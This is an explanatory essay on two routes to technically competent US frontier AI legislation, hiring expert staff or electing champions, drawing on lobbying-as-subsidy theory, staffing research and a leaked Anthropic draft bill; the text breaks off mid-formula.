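# Technical Staff or Elected Champions: Two Routes to Competent AI Legislation

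## How a law on advanced AI gets written, and what makes it sound

Laws on advanced AI govern how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier AI bill is one that places duties on the developers of those models. Writing one takes technical judgement that most legislators did not have when they took office. Someone has to decide which models the law covers, what their developers must do, and how an official could tell whether they have done it.

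A legislature can acquire that judgement in two ways. The staff route adds AI-literate people who work for legislators and never stand for election. The champion route elects members who devote limited time and political capital to AI bills, whether or not they have technical training. A legislature can do both, and a champion still needs staff. But a reformer or donor with a limited budget has to decide how much to put into each, and the two routes put knowledge in different places. Following one bill through the US Congress helps show where.

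### From an idea to a statute

A member of the House of Representatives who wants developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them will probably not write the bill. *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025), a statistical study of House aides, reports that bills are usually written by personal staff, the aides who work in one member's own office. These aides research the policy, draft the text and sound out the groups whose support the bill will need. Sometimes a lobbyist gives them a text, which they may alter before using it. The member decides whether the idea deserves the office's time.

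The draft then usually goes to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, the House's own nonpartisan drafting lawyers. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, counted 73 of them. In the two years of the 118th Congress (2023–24), the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for every one that House members introduced. Its mission is to express a member's policy clearly, faithfully and coherently. Because the lawyers serve the client's policy, they can put a mistaken idea about AI models into flawless legal English. Burke recently opened a "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and want no legal review, so a lobbyist's draft could in principle be introduced without any House lawyer having checked its substance. The office also teaches aides to judge whether a text does what its sponsor intends, mostly by drafting alongside them, but its workload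 leaves too little time for this.

Only a member can introduce a bill. The Speaker, on the advice of the nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and most bills get no further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the few bills that will get formal attention. That may start with a hearing, at which agencies, companies and advocacy groups give members their views on the proposal, though a bill can advance without one. The most important step is the markup, where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full House. Committee staff, who mostly owe their jobs to the majority party, run both hearings and markups, and the personal aides who wrote the bill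 have a smaller role.

A bill's text can change completely during committee markup. The chair chooses which version to put before the committee, and Davis and Rybicki (2023) note in *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* that a committee may report a bill with an entirely different text in place of the original. The sponsor's name can therefore end up on a text that someone else wrote.

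Majority party leaders decide which bills reach the House floor. Most bills that get a vote do so under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The rest need only a simple majority, on terms proposed by the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. Kao and Ji observe that members at this stage often follow party leadership rather than their own aides.

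The Senate then takes the bill through a similar process, but the final steps are harder. A single senator can block the quick way of bringing a bill up for debate, and closing debate normally takes 60 votes out of 100. If the Senate changes anything, the two chambers must exchange amendments or appoint a joint committee to agree on a text, and both must pass identical wording. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely happens. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsor must start again. Most state legislatures follow roughly the same process, with the governor signing or vetoing the bill.

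Unelected people do most of the writing, but elected officials decide at every stage whether a bill advances. Better staff can improve the text those officials consider. A champion can push for a bill to advance, but one who is neither a committee chair nor a party leader can get it through few stages alone.

### The people who do the writing

In a House office, the chief of staff reports to the member, and a legislative director runs the policy work. Under the director are legislative assistants, who each cover a set of subjects, and legislative correspondents, who mostly answer mail. Federal law caps the office at 18 permanent employees, and the Committee on House Administration's *Members’ Congressional Handbook* (2026) allows four more places for interns, part-timers and other special cases. Few offices reach the cap. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*,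 counted an average of 15 people per office, about eight of them in Washington and the rest in the member's district.

By Kao and Ji's count, only about a quarter of personal aides hold legislative jobs at any given time, which leaves roughly four people per office to cover all federal policy. Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional aides in 2017 and 2019 and report in *Congressional Brain Drain* that the average legislative aide worked on two to six issue areas every day, so AI is typically one of several issues an aide handles.

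Committee staff are more specialised, but there are far fewer of them than there once were. Petersen counted 1,891 House committee staff in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023. The steepest drop came between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third, from 1,947 to 1,258. Both groups are backed by support agencies, nonpartisan bodies that do research for the whole legislature. The Congressional Research Service explains policy and law, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. The legislature's staff capacity is the combined number, experience and expertise of all these people.

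House aides' pay is respectable by national standards but modest for people with technical skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) reports median pay in 2025, in 2026 dollars, of $80,110 for a legislative assistant, $122,657 for a legislative director and $190,046 for a chief of staff. These medians cover only aides who held one title in one office for the whole calendar year, so they leave out everyone who quit partway through. The Speaker sets a minimum salary of $45,000 and a maximum that is currently $228,000. On committees, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found that median pay for a chief counsel was $194,982 in 2024.

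Members have little room to pay more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Members’ Representational Allowance* (2026), the average office budget has been $1.93 million a year since 2023, and about 71% of it went on pay in 2025. A member who wants an AI specialist must therefore find both a salary and one of the 18 places, and House rules forbid hiring a consultant instead. This makes fellows very attractive. They are experts who join an office for a fixed term while an outside sponsor keeps paying them, and the Committee on House Administration does not count them towards the cap.

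Kao and Ji, working from House payrolls for 2016 to 2022, found that the average aide stayed in Congress for just over two years and held any one job title for 1.3 years. Furnas and LaPira found an average of 3.1 years in surveys that also covered the Senate. Part of the gap probably comes from method, since seven years of payroll records miss the parts of long careers that fall before or after that period. By either estimate, an aide who learned the subject while drafting a frontier AI bill may well have left before the second or third attempt to pass it.

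The trends don't favour the staff route either. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan found that House staffing fell again in 2025 under flat budgets, and that interns and other non-permanent workers made up about 19% of the workforce, nearly as much as legislative staff at 21%. Awan, a former director of strategy in the House's administrative office, told appropriators in *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026) that members have no reliable benchmark for a sustainable office, so each member sets pay and staffing by their own judgment, year by year.

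### Four tests of a sound bill

A sound bill satisfies four criteria. Its definitions pick out the models and developers its drafters have in mind. Developers can meet its duties, and outsiders can check that they have. Someone has the power and the information to enforce it. Officials can update it as the technology changes. Four hypothetical clauses from early drafts of the testing bill each fail one of these criteria.

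> "A developer is any person who trains or modifies an artificial intelligence system."

A definition this broad covers a student who adjusts a free model on a laptop and a hospital that tunes its software for reading X-rays, along with the handful of companies the member was worried about. A definition can also be too narrow. If it covers only models on sale to the public, it leaves out a more capable one that a company keeps for its own use. To spot either problem, an aide has to know how companies build and use models.

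> "A developer shall ensure that no model it releases can cause serious harm."

No test can establish that an advanced AI model is safe, so if a law simply requires developers to make their models safe, a developer cannot know whether it has complied and an inspector cannot prove a violation. A court will have to decide what the duty means after something goes wrong. A duty to run specified tests, keep the records and publish the results sounds less impressive, but a company can carry it out and an outsider can verify that it did. The hard part is then choosing the tests, because a developer could satisfy a badly chosen one without learning anything about its model.

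> "The Secretary of Commerce shall oversee compliance with this Act."

The clause gives the Secretary no right to demand test records, no power to impose penalties and no money for staff who could understand the records. The missing right to demand records matters most, because the company that built an unreleased model holds the facts about what it can do. Even a large fine deters little if nobody outside the company can find out about a violation.

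> "This Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations."

An Act might cover only models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into training a model. The threshold might cover exactly the right models when the Act is drafted. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so dangerous models start to fall below the threshold, and only a new Act could change it.

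The obvious fix is to let an agency revise the number, but a clause that does so has become harder to draft. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress must now be more explicit when it delegates authority, according to *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch Senate Appropriations Requests*, a submission from the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center. A clause such as "The agency may update this threshold as appropriate" invites a lawsuit. A safer clause states who may change the number, by what procedure and for what purpose.

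Meeting one of the four tests can make another harder to meet. A precise definition tends to become outdated quickly, while a loose one lasts longer but also covers a student with a laptop. The tests also measure only how well a bill is crafted. Someone who thinks Congress should leave AI companies alone can agree that a bill is sound and still vote against it, and a bill that requires almost nothing of developers can pass all the tests.

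### Enactment and capture

No step in the legislative process requires anyone to apply these tests. A committee chair may ignore a careful bill because it divides the party or because the calendar is full. A compromise may win the sixtieth vote in the Senate by removing the enforcement clause. Strong legislation can also contain weak text. By Burke's account, the annual defence bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages, drew more than 1,387 proposed amendments, and passed the House at 1,484 pages after members had agreed to 338 of them. An AI clause could become law as part of such a bill without having its own hearing.

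So a bill's success is poor evidence of its soundness, which limits what the research can settle. Kao and Ji, for instance, use the number of bills an office introduces as their main outcome, and also count laws passed and consider the importance of bills. These measures suit the question of how much aides contribute, but they cannot measure whether a definition fits its target.

A separate worry is capture, which happens when a law favours the industry it regulates, or another organised funder, over the public interest. Influence alone is not capture, because a company's engineer can improve a law by correctly pointing out that a threshold is wrong.

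Industry is the familiar source of capture. Developers bear the cost of any new duty, know more about their models than anyone else, and can offer legislators' aides their next job. LegiStorm, a firm that tracks congressional staff, counted 866 members and aides who moved from Congress into lobbying in 2025. The political scientists Anthony Madonna and Ian Ostrander, writing for Good Authority, argued that when Congress cuts its staff, lobbyists are happy to do the work for free. They cited a defence contractor's lobbyist who claimed that a bill on weapons purchasing had adopted the lobbyist's language word for word. The theory of lobbying as a legislative subsidy makes their argument more exact. Capture by industry does not always weaken a law, because a large developer may welcome expensive duties that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

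Advocacy funders can also have undue influence, though they have no product to sell. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe might pay a fellow's salary, and a group that opposes regulation on principle might spend heavily to elect its own champion. Either may be sincere, and either may be right, but voters did not choose its priorities, and an aide or member who depends on its money has a reason to please it whether or not the public benefits. Funders can gain this influence on either route to competence, by paying the experts on staff or by funding a champion's campaign.

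Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Proving it means showing that the law departs from the public interest, which people sharply dispute on this subject, and that the funder's influence caused the departure. The four tests help little, because a captured bill can pass all of them. An exemption that a company's lawyers wrote for that company alone may have a perfect definition, a duty that anyone can check, a well-equipped enforcer and a clear revision procedure.

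## Lobbying as free help to short-staffed legislators

An office with about four legislative aides can't write a frontier AI bill without taking time from other work. Lobbyists can do some of the work for free by providing draft clauses, briefings and estimates of how colleagues will vote. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) treat most lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning a grant of information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims.

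If the theory is right that lobbyists do work legislators lack the staff to do, hiring staff might make legislators less dependent on lobbyists. An elected champion would be the kind of legislator whom lobbyists on the same side most want to help.

### The puzzle of lobbying friends

Hall and Deardorff started from the odd fact that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already strongly support them. If lobbyists are trying to win votes, most of that money looks wasted. Bauer, Pool and Dexter reported the pattern in a 1963 study of business influence on American trade policy. Later, more systematic research also found that lobbyists concentrate on allies, avoid opponents and infrequently approach undecided legislators.

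One older theory treats lobbying as a trade, usually of campaign contributions for votes. Nobody can enforce such a bargain in court, so each side has a reason to take what it was promised and give nothing in return. The sums are also strangely small. In one of the most careful studies of the question, Thomas Stratmann found that farm groups' campaign funds bought votes with increases in contributions of only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff remark that at those prices legislators were practically giving their votes away. The theory also does not easily explain why offices regularly invite think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

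A second theory treats lobbying as persuasion. The lobbyist knows something the legislator doesn't, such as how voters at home feel or what a policy would do, and reveals it in the hope of changing the legislator's position. The difficulty is that the lobbyist has a reason to distort the truth, and the legislator knows it. Persuasion models also predict that lobbyists will spend most of their time on legislators who might change their minds. A later version, by Austen-Smith and Wright, allows for visits to weak allies whom the other side is trying to win over, but it still can't explain the attention lobbyists give their firmest supporters.

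A legislator who only has to vote yes or no can take cues from committee reports, party leaders, colleagues and polls, and gains little from a lobbyist's forty-page analysis. The analysis is far more useful to someone who has to write the bill, and much of the work on a frontier AI bill is drafting.

### A limited budget of effort

The subsidy theory assumes that influencing policy takes effort, because legislators have to write proposals, build coalitions and negotiate. Only voting takes little effort. The theory also assumes that legislators can put in only so much effort and that each cares about several policies at once, some more than others. Lobbyists, by contrast, work on a few issues and know them well.

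Hall and Deardorff suppose a member wants "progress" on these policies. Progress could mean moving a policy closer to what the member prefers, making such a change more likely, or delaying a change for the worse. The member and staff have a fixed stock of effort, including time, information and expertise, so an aide who spends an hour on AI has one less hour for crop prices.

The paper then borrows a diagram from the economics of consumer choice. One axis measures progress on the lobbyist's issue, say AI, and the other measures progress on everything else. A downward-sloping budget line marks the combinations that the office can achieve with all its resources. Each preference curve joins combinations that the member values equally. The office's best option is the point where the budget line just touches the highest curve within reach. At that point, the progress on other issues that the member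 would give up for slightly more progress on AI equals what the office would have to give up.

A lobbyist who subsidises a member moves the member's budget line, so the member can do more toward the goals they already have. Buying or persuading a member changes what the member wants, which shifts their indifference curves instead.

The line can move in two ways. If a lobbyist hands over material for a speech on AI that the member had already decided to give, the office saves a few hours that it can use for anything. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant, and it shifts the whole line outward. They assume that an office with more time still divides it among issues in the same proportions. A member who mostly works on other subjects will therefore use most of the saved time on those, and the lobbyist will get little extra work on AI.

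A matching grant avoids much of this leakage, and the authors think it describes lobbying better. A lobbyist can't introduce a bill or call in a favour from the member's colleagues, so the office has to contribute some of its own work. In their example, a lobbyist brings a member a good idea for an amendment. The member tells an aide to drop other work and help the lobbyist develop the details, write a speech and find support. The office gets more help as it puts in more work. Each hour it spends on the shared issue therefore produces more progress than before, while an hour on any other issue produces the same amount, so the budget line rotates instead of shifting. The office does more work on the lobbyist's issue, and the tasks at the bottom of the aide's list may never get done.

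### What the theory predicts

If lobbying is free help, it makes sense to lobby legislators who already agree. An ally will use the help as the lobbyist intended, and the strongest ally will add the most effort to it. An opponent would waste it, and an uncommitted member might too. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbying mainly to affect how hard allies work, so a study that looks only at votes would miss most of its effect.

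Among members equally committed to an issue, the theory predicts that lobbyists will help those who can make the most progress with that help, such as committee leaders, who control the agenda and have more professional staff. On an AI bill, lobbyists would therefore achieve more by helping a sympathetic chair of the relevant committee than by helping an equally keen newcomer. Allied legislators also have good reason to seek out lobbyists themselves. Earlier fieldwork by David Whiteman found that congressional offices often contacted like-minded lobbyists to ask for help.

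Groups with expertise but no money for elections can also give legislators free help. Some have an advantage, because offices and journalists tend to trust their research more than a company's. An AI developer and a charity worried about catastrophic risk can each give draft text to a friendly legislator's office.

The authors do expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a member has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and its outcome is in doubt. Those conditions produce the dramatic scenes that journalists cover, but the authors think they seldom coincide in a process that runs mostly through committees and private negotiation. An AI bill that reached the Senate floor one vote short of sixty might well meet all three conditions.

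Hall and Deardorff compare their model with earlier findings but leave its new predictions for others to test. The model explains why lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, but this is only modest evidence in its favour, because they designed it to explain that pattern. A harder test is whether legislators with fewer resources rely more on outside help, especially from people they agree with.

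### An illustration: one office with 100 hours

The following example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how this theory relates staff, lobbyists and champions. A legislator's office has 100 hours to spend on legislation, and each unit of progress on AI takes 4 hours. The legislator gives AI a tenth of the office's time, so the office spends 10 hours on AI and makes 2.5 units of progress.

| What changes | Hours of work on AI | Units of AI progress |
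| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 2.5 |
| 40 extra hours of general staff time | 14 | 3.5 |
| A lobbyist matches the office hour for hour | 20, half of them the lobbyist's | 5 |
| 40 extra hours of staff time reserved for AI | 40 | 10 |
| A champion gives AI half of the original 100 hours | 50 | 12.5 |

General staff add little AI work because the member still gives AI only a tenth of the time, so 36 of 40 new hours go to other subjects. Reserving the 40 hours for AI prevents that, but the office then moves its own 10 hours of AI work elsewhere, so the total is 40 hours rather than 50. A small reserved grant would achieve much less. If an outside programme supplied only 8 hours of AI work, the member could cut the office's own contribution to 2.8 hours, for a total of 10.8, enough for 2.7 units. An expert on loan changes an office's AI output much more when the expert brings more time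 than the office would have spent anyway.

A unit of progress still takes 4 hours of work, but the lobbyist matches the office's hours, so the office supplies only 2 of them. In the table, the office is assumed to keep its own contribution at 10 hours. If the member responded to this help by putting in 20, the lobbyist would add 20 more, and progress would reach 10 units at the expense of other issues.

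A champion has the same number of hours as an ordinary member and needs as many of them for each unit, but has different priorities. In the theory, staff change the number of hours available, subsidies change how many of the member's own hours each unit takes, and elections change the member's priorities. The effects of these changes multiply. The 40 general hours that gave the ordinary member 1 more unit would give the champion 5, because the champion would spend half of them on AI. An hour-for-hour match would add 2.5 units to the ordinary member's total and 12.5 to the champion's. A lobbyist who shares both members' aims would pick the champion, provided the lobbyist has the 50 hours needed for the match.

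The ranking in the table depends on the assumed numbers. A champion who gave AI 30 hours instead of 50 would make 7.5 units of progress, fewer than the ordinary member with 40 reserved hours. The example also assumes every hour is equally skilled, but an aide who understands how developers test models might do in one hour what takes a generalist four. It leaves out the cost of gaining an extra hour through hiring, lobbying or an election campaign. It also leaves out votes and committee power, without which even the champion's 12.5 units may achieve nothing.

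The table's biggest omission is whose aims the text serves. It counts a unit of progress the same whether the member's aide or a developer's lawyer wrote the clause.

### When allies want different clauses

This omission does no harm in the basic model, because Hall and Deardorff assume that the member and the lobbyist want the same thing. The lobbyist therefore has good reason to give sound advice and no reason to mislead. Hall and Deardorff think members can usually tell what a group wants from its testimony, reports and past positions. They add that a lobbyist caught lying can lose access to Capitol Hill.

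They also concede that allies may share an objective but disagree about the specific policy that should achieve it, and that the problem of misleading advice may then return. This could easily happen with a frontier AI bill. A member and a developer may both sincerely want a federal law that requires safety testing, but they may still disagree about who chooses the tester, what the tester may see and how much proof an official needs before stopping a release. The developer has money at stake in each of these decisions. Press releases won't necessarily reveal the disagreement, which may be over a subordinate clause deep in the bill.

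Staff therefore also read other people's drafts critically, a job the hours example doesn't count. Reading a clause takes less time than writing one, so even a small technical staff might protect an office from a good deal of bad text. But critical reading still takes some time and requires the same kind of knowledge as writing. An office that accepted a draft because it had no AI specialist will struggle to spot what is missing from it.

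Free help can distort what a legislature works on even when lobbyists and legislators agree on every clause. Hall and Deardorff argue that such lobbying can compromise representation even though no legislator takes a bribe or betrays a belief. Each member works harder on causes whose backers can afford to send help, and business interests have far more lobbyists than anyone else. How bad this is depends on the type of grant. Under a simple grant, the office spends some of the time it saves on constituents it would otherwise have neglected. Under a matching grant, the office may put more of its own effort into the lobbyist's cause. Laws against bribery can do little in either case because no trade takes place.

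Legislators can also prompt this help. Ellis and Groll (2019), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, model a policymaker and a lobby that can both gather information and pay for the work of making policy. Lobbyists choose when to offer a subsidy, and policymakers can deliberately induce one. The outcome depends on which side is short of resources, what the policymaker already believes, how salient the policy is and how good each side is at gathering information. In the model, either side can gain an advantage from being short of resources. One plausible reason is that when an office visibly lacks the resources to develop a bill, an interested lobby has a reason to do the work for it.

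If legislators behave this way, a member who gets free drafting help because the office looks short-staffed has less reason to ask for a bigger staff budget. New staff might also replace work that lobbyists were already doing, in which case total output would rise by less than the example suggests. Someone worried about capture would still welcome that change, because an aide who answers to the member would write the text instead of a lobbyist.

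### Borrowed text in the states

Researchers can test the theory in US state legislatures, which differ widely in staff, pay and time in session, and where matching text helps identify borrowed bills. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used such text matches in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* to study which legislators relied on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), assembling two datasets of the bills. ALEC brings state legislators together with companies and circulates ready-made bills favourable to business.

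Legislators were more likely to rely on ALEC's text when they lacked the time and resources to develop policy themselves, and especially when they already sympathised with business. Both findings fit the subsidy theory, since a free bill is more useful to legislators who are short of help, and they take bills from groups whose aims they share. If money or pressure alone explained the borrowing, there would be less reason to expect staff and time to matter.

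In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray studied a broader kind of borrowing. A state that adopts a policy from another state can adapt the text to its own circumstances or simply copy it. The researchers compared the wording of state laws on the same subjects and related the overlap to legislative professionalism, a standard measure that combines legislators' pay, session length and staff resources. Less professional legislatures copied more of their text.

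Both studies support the idea that legislatures short of resources borrow more, but neither isolates the effect of staff. Legislatures with few aides usually also have short sessions and low pay, and their politics may differ from those of well-staffed ones. Hiring ten aides and changing nothing else might therefore reduce copying by much less than the comparison between states implies.

Copying also doesn't reliably make a law better or worse. A small state that copies a carefully written AI law from a larger one could get better definitions than its own aides would have produced, and companies would have one set of rules to follow instead of two. It could also copy a mistake, or a threshold that has become outdated since the first state chose it. Text matching can trace wording to its source but doesn't test whether the law works. It also misses help that leaves no shared wording, such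 as a warning that an amendment will lose three votes.

### The draft that Anthropic took to Congress

A leak gave outsiders a rare look at this kind of help with AI legislation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing congressional offices a complete draft of a federal frontier AI bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed Politico's account, which relied on three people who knew of the effort.

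The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

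Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft federal law would also preempt, or override, state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

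Many AI safety advocates reacted angrily. They usually drew comparisons with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Many of their objections correspond to the tests of a sound bill.

Critics doubted that the evaluations in Anthropic's draft bill would reveal much. The draft set no standards for evaluators and required no licence, so evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers could easily comply with such a duty without telling the public much.

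Enforcement drew even more criticism. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft gave no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Because state legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend models over catastrophic risk, Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a model harder to stop than under existing law.

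In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also worries that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would then have to win in court with evidence from a witness the defendant had hired.

The draft's rules would also be hard to update. Hashim reported that it did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because preemption would stop states from tightening their own rules, only a new Act of Congress could strengthen the system. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, thought that a law displacing so many state protections should at least create federal rules that could be updated over time.

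Hashim, a harsh critic of the draft overall, still judged it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security practices, on models that escape containment and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. One might expect a developer to know more than most congressional aides about all three. Critics found the draft weakest in the parts that decided who could overrule the developer. This pattern is consistent with an informed ally sharing a legislator's broad aim but having its own interests in the details, though other explanations are possible. Anthropic may sincerely fear that officials would abuse a power to halt models, and it gave that reason when defending the draft.

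### What the company said, and who asked for the text

At first, Anthropic supported the bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quoted a statement that the bill represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Under the framework, according to Quartz (2026), federal law should preempt state rules only if it was at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals.

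After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a more detailed reply in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. Cimino said the company took the damage and injury thresholds directly from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency but also to apply a meaningful standard, because that power is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino compared this to how the law handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

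Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace and chemical hazards involve ordinary amounts of danger, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. Whether a court should review a shutdown first depends on which is the greater danger, a wrongful shutdown or a catastrophic release during the delay. Better drafting can make either rule clearer, but it can't settle the choice between them.

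Anthropic promised a definite change only on preemption. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said a new version would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The company offered further discussion on the other points.

Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a small number of offices already working on the subject. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in December that some offices had requested language reflecting the company's approach. But he said the team had gone beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document, which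 he had not read and whose preemption language was too broad.

Both accounts come from the company, and neither identifies the offices, so it is hard to know how much the offices asked for. If the accounts are right, lobbyists gave free labour to offices that already cared about the issue and had invited the help. That closely fits the subsidy theory, and is much what Hall and Deardorff, and Ellis and Groll, would expect. It would also show that an office that wants a few paragraphs on testing may receive a whole regulatory system, including answers to questions it hadn't asked.

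None of this shows that Anthropic captured anyone. An office could sensibly have used the draft as free help, keeping the security provisions and discarding the rest. But the public scrutiny came from specialists at LawAI, Encode and AVERI, who within days published detailed objections that any congressional aide could use. This was free help too, from groups with their own aims, and they could offer it only because somebody had leaked the draft.

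## How much staff change what a legislator produces

A bill lists its sponsor but not the aides who wrote it. If one House office produces twice as many bills as another, an outsider can't tell whether it has better aides or a more energetic member. Comparing well-staffed offices with poorly staffed ones doesn't separate the two explanations, because energetic members may also attract the best aides. The studies of copied state laws had a similar weakness.

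A donor deciding whether to pay for AI staff needs to know what the same legislator would produce with different aides. The best evidence comes from aides who change jobs.

### Following aides from one office to another

Kao and Ji based their study on aides' moves between House offices. They used 2.9 million payments in the House's spending records for 2016 to 2022 to work out which office each of about 15,000 personal aides worked for in every quarter. About 2,800 of the aides changed offices. Because the member stays behind when an aide moves, a researcher can separate what the two contribute. Economists call this a mover design and have long used it to separate the effects of workers and employers on wages.

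Suppose office A produces 20 bills a quarter and office B produces 10. An aide moves from A to B, and nothing else changes. If A's output falls to 17 and B's rises to 13, the aide probably accounted for 3 bills a quarter. If neither office's output changes, the aide made little difference, and A's lead must come from its member or its other aides.

In practice several aides may join or leave an office at once, so Kao and Ji estimate everyone's contribution together. They treat an office's output in a quarter as a sum:

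> bills = contributions of all the aides in the office + contribution of the office itself + effect of the quarter + chance

Each aide's contribution stays the same from office to office. The effect of the quarter covers anything that speeds up or slows down the whole House, such as an election. The office's own contribution is what remains after accounting for the aides and the quarter, and much of it presumably comes from the member.

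With these numbers, a researcher can split the gap in output between any two offices into a staff share and a member share. Suppose aides contributed 9 of office A's 20 bills and the member 11, while in office B the aides and the member contributed 5 each. Office A produced 10 more bills than office B, and its aides contributed 4 more than B's aides, so the staff share of the gap is 40%.

Kao and Ji's real result is close to this invented one. They compare offices above the median with offices below it and conclude that aides account for at least 40% of the gap in bills. This is a share of the difference between offices, not the share of bills that aides write. If every office had equally good aides, aides would account for none of the gap, even if they drafted every word.

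The exact share depends on the method. The linear model in the table below is the sum above. The Bayesian model also assumes that aides' contributions follow a common statistical pattern, which keeps one unusual quarter from making an aide look exceptional.

| Output | Staff share of the gap, linear model | Staff share of the gap, Bayesian model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bills the office backed from the day of introduction | 49% | 37% |
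| Those that left committee | 20–25% | 44% |
| Those that passed the House | 20–25% | 44% |
| Those that became law | about 40% | 53% |

The linear model's figures dip in the middle of the legislative process. Kao and Ji suggest that committee staff and party politics matter more at those stages. That is plausible, but the dip disappears in the Bayesian model. The figures in the table also leave out aides who never changed offices. Including them raises the Bayesian share for bills from 37% to 63%.

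### What the 40% includes

Aides don't move at random. A member with a new agenda might hire aides to carry it out, and the office would then produce more bills whoever it hired. To check for this, Kao and Ji looked at output before and after each aide's first move. They found no trend beforehand, a jump in the quarter of the move, and little change afterwards. If ambition in the new office had been building slowly, output would have risen gradually.

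A sudden change could still mislead Kao and Ji, for instance if a member won an important post and hired for it in the same quarter. They tried to rule this out by using moves that had little to do with the aide's talent, such as those that follow a boss's election defeat. They estimated the staff share at about 85%, but with so much uncertainty that they treat it only as a sanity check. Random assignment, which researchers have used to test outside expert help, would be more convincing, but House offices don't hire staff at random.

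The estimate of an aide's effect also includes anything that follows the aide from job to job. Kao and Ji point out that this could include lobbyists who supply the aide with ideas or even finished bills. If the subsidy theory is right, some of the most productive aides may simply be those who get the most help from lobbyists. Similarly, the estimate of the office's effect includes any lasting advantage the member has, such as chairing a committee throughout the period.

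Kao and Ji's term "bills written" is generous, because it covers every bill that a member backed as an original co-sponsor, meaning from the day of introduction. The average office had 16.3 of these per quarter. Burke's figures for 2023–24 imply that House members introduced a little over 10,000 bills in two years, or about three per member per quarter, so most of the bills in the count must be joint efforts. Some offices will have drafted part of such a bill, and others may have done little more than agree to sign it.

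Talent is very unevenly spread among aides. In the Bayesian model, the average aide adds 1.4 bills a quarter, but the median aide adds almost none, which makes sense because most aides don't work on legislation. A handful match a typical representative. Compared with an ordinary non-legislative post, the same person's output is three or four times as high in a legislative assistant or legislative director job, but only about 0.3 times as high in a chief of staff job. An office that promotes its AI specialist to chief of staff may therefore get fewer AI bills.

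An aide's effect on an office disappears in the quarter they leave, so Kao and Ji infer that it depends on the aide's work, not on any lasting change in how the office runs. An aide one standard deviation more productive than another stays in Congress about five months less, so a strong AI hire may leave sooner than a typical aide.

### Why strong members gain more from strong aides

The sum above assumes that an aide adds the same number of bills in any office. Kao and Ji also tried a formula that lets the member's skill affect how much the aides are worth:

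> output = (T^ρ + M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

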